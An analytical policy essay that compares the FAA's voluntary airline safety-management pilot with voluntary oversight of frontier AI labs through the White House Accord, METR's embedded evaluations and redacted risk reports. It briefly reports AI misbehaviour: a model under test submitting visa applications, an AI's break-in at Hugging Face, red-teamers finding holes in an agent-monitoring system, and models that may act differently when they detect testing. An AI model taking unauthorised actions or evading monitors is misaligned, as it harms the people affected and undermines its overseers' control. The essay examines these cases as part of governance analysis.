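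A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary scheme for giving US national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government has no power under the scheme to approve or block a release. By early August, the White House was reviewing the finished framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before public release, and the threshold for qualifying is classified.

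These schemes are more like testing an aircraft than overseeing an airline. Testers learn what one model can do and how easily they can get around its safeguards, but much less about how the company finds hazards or who there can accept a risk. The tests may also come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate basis for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

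### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and its later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI.) Amazon and Microsoft, which have published frameworks, are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers:

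1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above.

The second and third layers resemble safety assurance, and the fourth gives senior people some of the responsibility that Part 5 gives to an accountable executive. But a committee that oversees the work has less direct control over money and staff than that executive does.

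The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The White House said the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

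The roadmap is the closest thing in AI to an airline's implementation plan, but it allows far less time. Volunteers in the pilot project took about a year to complete a plan and get it validated, while the AI companies have one month between announcing a roadmap and having minimum standards in place. They can probably do that only if the standards are modest or they already meet most of them.

It is too early to say what the auditors will learn. Each company hires its own, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline. The accord created no legal duties and, as Duball reported, had no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but that is much vaguer than the order Congress gave the FAA in 2010.

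The task force has pressed companies in other ways. Its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It told developers to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

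On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices, and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, on more limited terms.

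Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The terms had recently been stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts.

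Deeper access came with more redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Outside readers can therefore see how far they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it.

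OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. It is too early to know what they will learn. In an earlier exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These exercises are close to what safety assurance is supposed to do, because they test whether a control works instead of whether the company has one.

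Before the announcement, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that any authority it had would depend on Anthropic's consent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is financially more independent than an ordinary auditor because it took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it did accept free use of the company's models.

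SE Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. An airline could also leave the pilot project at any time, but the FAA still controlled its certificate and could inspect it the next day. METR has no such power over AI companies.

### Do companies follow their frameworks?

The most detailed published check concerns one threshold at one company. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below a factor of two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

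METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarised the results:

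| Measure | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

These ranges are too wide to prove that Anthropic misjudged its threshold, and METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Still, METR reviewed the evidence behind Anthropic's rating and publicly disagreed with part of it. By contrast, years after the FAA validated American's SMS, auditors found that FAA inspectors did not routinely check how the airline had rated its risks.

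Studies that cover more companies rely on public documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies against the promises they made from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a company that protects its weights well and discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so the score measures disclosure better than it measures security.

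*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores reflect what the frameworks contain and don't measure whether companies follow them.

### The pilot project's parts, one by one

| Part of the pilot project | Nearest equivalent in AI | What is missing |
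|---|---|---|
| Common template | The EU code of practice, and the accord's four layers | A detailed list of requirements that all the US developers use |
| Gap analysis | Outside comparisons, such as the one by Stelling and colleagues | Each company's own comparison with a shared standard |
| Implementation plan | The roadmaps due by December 31, 2026 | An outside body that must approve them |
| Staged levels | None | Agreed steps that show how far a company has got |
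| Validation by the regulator | The EU AI Office's review of frameworks, and private evaluators in the US | A federal agency that judges a developer's whole system |
| Shared lessons | Meetings under the accord, and METR's work across several companies | A regular exchange that includes future inspectors |

The lack of a common template explains several of the other gaps. AI developers in the United States have nothing as specific as the FAA's numbered expectations to compare themselves with. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the standards they produce by January 31 could become a template if all the signatories adopt the same text. If each company writes its own minimum standards, there will be six more documents that are hard to compare.

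Some frameworks have levels, but they mostly rank how dangerous a model might be and what protection it needs. The pilot project's levels described an airline's progress, from planning to continuous improvement. A developer could therefore apply its highest level of protection to a model while still having only a rudimentary system for finding new hazards.

In the pilot project, specialists at FAA headquarters gained much of the experience with validation. In AI, METR and a few similar organisations are getting most of the practice in reading internal risk assessments, while government testers are learning about models. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. Even if governments take up the proposal, paying for evaluators would not by itself give public officials the same skills.

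The best example of shared lessons is METR's first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. Each company got a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. One team could therefore use similar methods to compare four companies, much as the FAA's Program Office could compare airlines. The companies learned less about one another, since each saw only its own private report and whatever the others agreed to release.

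## How well does the airline comparison fit frontier AI?

The airline comparison fits frontier AI only in part. The pilot project had behind it a regulator that could ground an airline, detailed technical rules, and decades of accident records, and AI has little of any of these. AI has some advantages, such as having only a handful of companies to oversee. Voluntary checks on AI companies may well make later rules easier to write, but the airline record gives little reason to expect the checks to also produce government reviewers who can judge a company's risk assessments.

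The argument from airlines to AI runs as follows:

1. Voluntary practice built competence at airlines and at the FAA.
2. That competence made the 2015 mandate workable.
3. Frontier AI resembles the airlines in the respects that mattered.
4. So voluntary assurance of AI now, meaning checks on whether companies' safety measures work, would make later rules workable.

### Who has compared AI with aviation?

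Nobody seems to have applied the FAA's pilot project to AI, so the detailed comparison below is new and no critic has tested it. Researchers have instead borrowed from other parts of aviation.

In the closest earlier work, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw four lessons from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia and two are for national regulators.

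Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* comes closest to the argument above. During the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, he wrote that early airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and that these practices later became the foundation for FAA rules. He thought AI could follow the same path but doubted there was enough time.

Other writers want AI to copy aviation's reporting systems. An article in Gizmodo recommends aviation's pooled data and anonymous, non-punitive reports as a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from legal liability and to set up independent investigators. *Beyond Training* also looks at finance and pharmaceuticals, and concludes that none of the three industries is a complete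 template.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers also study the FAA's structure and powers as a possible blueprint for an AI regulator, and calls this line of work quite optimistic. The Southwest and American audits are a reason for more caution, because FAA inspectors let weak risk assessments through despite the agency's structure and powers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, and in internal surveys 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management. The paper argues that AI auditors risk becoming "rubber stamps" unless they are independent of the companies they audit and have their own technical expertise.

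### Did voluntary practice build competence?

For airlines, it probably did. Nine had reached the project's top level a year before the rule took effect.

The keenest airlines needed less help than most and might have built good systems anyway, but even they could benefit from having their work checked. Paul Morell, who ran safety at US Airways, told Airport Improvement that the airline took part because "it's better to be a part of something and build it". Miami Air was keen too, but it rated itself too generously until its FAA mentor challenged its answers.

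The evidence about the FAA is weaker. Its inspectors got some practice reviewing plans, but years later many could not or did not review a risk rating.

The best defence of voluntary practice is that the FAA organised it badly. It might have worked much better if the FAA had given inspectors real risk assessments to judge and later told them which ones had turned out wrong.

This defence is plausible but incomplete, because more practice would not have helped inspectors whose managers misunderstood what inspectors were for. Contrary to FAA guidance, FAA managers overseeing Southwest told the DOT Office of Inspector General that finding the root cause of a problem was the airline's responsibility and that inspectors should stay out of it.

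### Did that competence make the mandate workable?

The voluntary phase probably helped make the mandate workable, in the sense that airlines could build their systems in three years and the FAA could process their plans. But the audits suggest that the FAA was not very good at telling a good risk assessment from a bad one at Southwest or American.

Canada's airlines built the basic parts of an SMS quickly without a long voluntary phase, which suggests that voluntary practice may be useful but not necessary. If companies can learn quickly under a legal deadline, a government has less reason to delay that deadline until they have practised.

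The pilot project's clearest contribution to the rule was information, such as cost figures and sample plans, which the FAA could use even if its inspectors' skills didn't improve.

AI rules may already have benefited in the same way. Several developers had published safety frameworks before California required them, so legislators could see what a framework looked like and what companies were willing to put in one. Three states have now passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). But requiring a company to publish a framework is much easier than checking whether its reasoning is sound.

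### Does frontier AI resemble the airlines?

| Condition | Airlines in the voluntary phase | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expected mandate | Congress ordered one in August 2010 | State and EU laws, but no federal order | Partly |
| An agreed international template | ICAO's framework, which the FAA turned into numbered expectations | The EU code of practice, which not every company has signed | Partly |
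| A regulator with licences and staff | The FAA certified every airline and had about 4,000 inspectors | No licensing agency for AI developers | No |
| Binding technical rules underneath | Detailed rules on maintenance, training and operations | Mostly duties to assess, disclose and report | No |
| Known hazards and accident data | Decades of accidents and flight data | Some incidents, but no record of the worst outcomes | No |
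| Number of companies | About 90 | A handful | AI is easier |
| Legal protection for shared data | A federal statute from 2012 | Mainly contracts between companies and evaluators | Partly |
| Stable technology | The same aircraft types flew for many years | Developers replace models within months | No |

**An expected mandate.** Most airlines joined the pilot project after Congress had ordered a rule. The White House Accord puts much less pressure on AI companies. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that it leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. But companies that do business in Europe and California already face legal duties, and they may prefer one system that satisfies the strictest rules to several. The EU code could then become a template even for American companies, though a company that dislikes the code could still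 build something else.

**Licences and inspectors.** An FAA inspector who met resistance could ultimately threaten an airline's certificate, but AI developers do not need a licence to train or release a model. Even so, ARI writes that the Trump administration is regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria, although its voluntary early-access scheme gives it no formal power to block them. This gives the administration leverage, but companies learn little from it. They cannot use unspecified criteria to find their own gaps, as airlines could by reading the FAA's expectations.

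The government's AI testing centre is also a less settled institution than the FAA. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, points out that it has changed its name twice and is still part of the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists. The FAA has similar problems with data analysts, but it can recruit inspectors from a large pool of pilots and mechanics. Far fewer people have worked on frontier models, and AI companies want to hire them too.

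An FAA inspector who could not judge a risk rating could still check whether the airline followed the technical regulations. A reviewer at an AI company has very few such rules to check, so most of the job is judging the company's reasoning, which is the task FAA inspectors had the most trouble with.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) supports binding rules by arguing that they contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Aircraft and navigation also got much better over those decades, so the figure does not measure what the rules achieved. Most of the improvement came long before most US airlines adopted SMS, which suggests that people should be careful about crediting SMS with aviation's safety record.

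AI could acquire technical rules faster than aviation did, because researchers can borrow from older industries. For example, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, draws on nuclear power and aviation for the components of AI risk thresholds. But setting a threshold requires some agreement about how to measure the risk.

**Hazards and data.** The FAA could study 123 airline accidents when it estimated what an SMS might achieve. A major malfunction in flight normally triggers a review of how the failed part was designed, made and maintained, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). Nobody has a comparable record for, say, a model that escapes its developer's control and causes a catastrophe.

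Experts disagree even about what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls this question more contested in AI than an airworthiness standard is in aviation. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. They had excellent access, so secrecy did not cause this uncertainty.

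Still, airlines do not foresee everything either. Kathy Fox, then chair of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, told the Flight Safety Foundation that an SMS "can't be expected to predict and deal with every possible occurrence in advance". AI companies also have a growing number of smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI, which they can learn from as airlines learn from near misses. But these incidents may not resemble the worst failures closely enough to show how likely those are.

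**Protection for shared data.** AI evaluators mostly rely on confidentiality agreements, which may not keep a document out of a lawsuit. The 2012 statute protecting airlines' data did not guarantee that either, so AI companies have less protection than airlines mainly when they share information with the government. This gap is one of the easier ones to close because legislators could pass a similar law without first solving any technical problem.

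**Speed.** An airline that joined the pilot project in 2007 had almost eight years before the rule took effect. By the time METR published its review of a February Anthropic risk report in May 2026, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

A good reply to this objection is that an SMS is a company's way of finding and handling hazards, which can stay the same while the products change. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and a new review when a company releases a model or has a serious incident. An evaluator who learns how a developer makes decisions could use that knowledge on the next model. The technical work would still need constant updating, because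 a test that was difficult for one model may be trivial for its successor.

Commercial incentives differ too. Brundage and colleagues note that airlines have a strong interest in safety, since far fewer people would fly if flying were dangerous. An AI company's customers may never notice a risk that falls mostly on other people, and a more careful company could fall behind a faster one. Airlines also compete, but they usually gain little from flying a new aircraft a few months before their rivals.

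### Where AI has the advantage

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to oversee than aviation does. The FAA had about 60 inspectors overseeing maintenance at American Airlines. Assigning 60 government reviewers to each of six AI companies would take 360 people, equal to about 9% of the FAA's Flight Standards inspector workforce in 2014. Hiring 360 people with the right expertise would be difficult, but a much smaller task than building another FAA. With so few companies, reviewers could also get to know each one well.

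The small number of frontier AI companies also has drawbacks. Experts tend to know each other, which makes independent assessment harder. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet an accountant's standard of independence. If one of six companies refuses to take part, a large share of the industry is missing, whereas six of 83 airlines could stay out of the pilot project without much effect.

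Outside assessors already work inside some AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR does, that testing a model shortly before its release is not enough. One reason is that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

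Finally, an evaluator with access to an AI model can often repeat a test to see how often the model fails. An FAA inspector could not repeat Southwest's gusty landing at Bradley a thousand times to see how often the wings would strike the runway. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

Repeating a test helps less if the model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo lists this as another limitation of testing a finished model. Even a thousand identical results might then show only how the model behaves in tests.

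### Would voluntary assurance make later AI rules workable?

Voluntary adoption would probably help with the easiest parts of a rule to write, such as what a safety framework must contain, which records a company must keep and what access evaluators need. Companies and evaluators are working these out now, and legislators can copy what succeeds.

It is much less likely to give a future regulator the skill to judge risk assessments, because few officials are doing that work. Governments could send staff to join the evaluators' teams and watch, but the FAA's experience suggests that watching is not enough. Those officials should therefore also write down their own judgement of each rating before they see the evaluators'.

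Alternatively, the regulator may not need this skill, because private auditors could have it. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors. A non-profit body would set standards for them, subject to government approval, and could remove their accreditation. This is more realistic than expecting a government to outbid AI companies for staff. But someone still has to notice when an auditor does poor work. The outside representatives who approved Southwest's used aircraft did not examine the full records, yet the FAA officials overseeing them considered them "the best we have". The local inspectors who had found the problems did not know how to report them to those officials.

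Wildeford worries instead that voluntary commitments may fail before any rule arrives. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. He also argues that competition rewards companies that cut corners, and that a catastrophic AI failure might leave no chance to learn from the mistake. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary measures for long, but weaker reasons not to adopt them, since voluntary work and legislation can go on at the same time. Congress ordered the airline mandate three years into the pilot project, and the project continued for four more years.

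### Accepting or challenging a "very low" rating

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a real example of the judgement a reviewer has to make. The company rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research as "very low". The worry is that a model that can do researchers' work might speed up dangerous research, or AI development itself, beyond what people can handle.

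Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the rating was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five employees at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

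METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in this evidence:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%". If they had all privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have given the same reassuring result.
- One of the five employees never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no.
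- The survey's introduction told employees that it was for deciding whether to rule out a higher risk level, and Anthropic questioned only those whose answers pointed to more risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
- Ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI did all the experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up dangerously.

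METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and there were no credible reports of the model doing so in the months the public had been using it. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

A reviewer can accept a rating and still reject the argument for it. Rejecting a weak argument matters because the company may use it again for the next model, when the correct rating could be different. METR recommended adding an answer option such as "<1%", surveying more people and wording the questions more neutrally. But a reviewer who had to decide before the model's release would not have had months of public use to rely on, and might reasonably have rejected this rating.

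FAA inspectors faced a similar problem at American, where a mechanic had failed to inspect an aircraft for damage after a bird strike. According to *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls* (2021), the inspector general's full report on the airline, American described the potential outcome as the aircraft departing without the inspection, and rated the risk low. As with the tyre pressure checks, this description left out the accident that might follow.

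| What the reviewer needs | METR, on Anthropic's rating | FAA inspectors, on Southwest's and American's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| To know which outcome the company should rate | Saw that dangerous acceleration could come before full automation | Accepted ratings that described the mistake and left out the possible accident |
| To know how the company reached its rating | Had the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up | Could ask for the records, but often did not |
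| Independent evidence | Ran its own tests and considered months of public use | Had inspection results and safety reports, but did not routinely use them to check ratings |
| A method for questioning the rating | Had studied how badly people estimate AI's effect on their work | Had a general SMS course and little guidance on reviewing ratings |
| Authority to insist on a change | None | Legal powers, but not always support from managers |

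An experienced maintenance inspector knows why bird strikes are dangerous. For the most part, though, the FAA's inspectors had not been trained to apply that knowledge to an airline's risk rating, and their managers did not expect them to. METR had a method for rating risk but knew much less about the hazard, because nobody has seen what happens when AI automates research.

METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. If METR had rejected the rating, Anthropic could have kept the model on the market and, under the terms of that review, stopped METR from publishing its objections.
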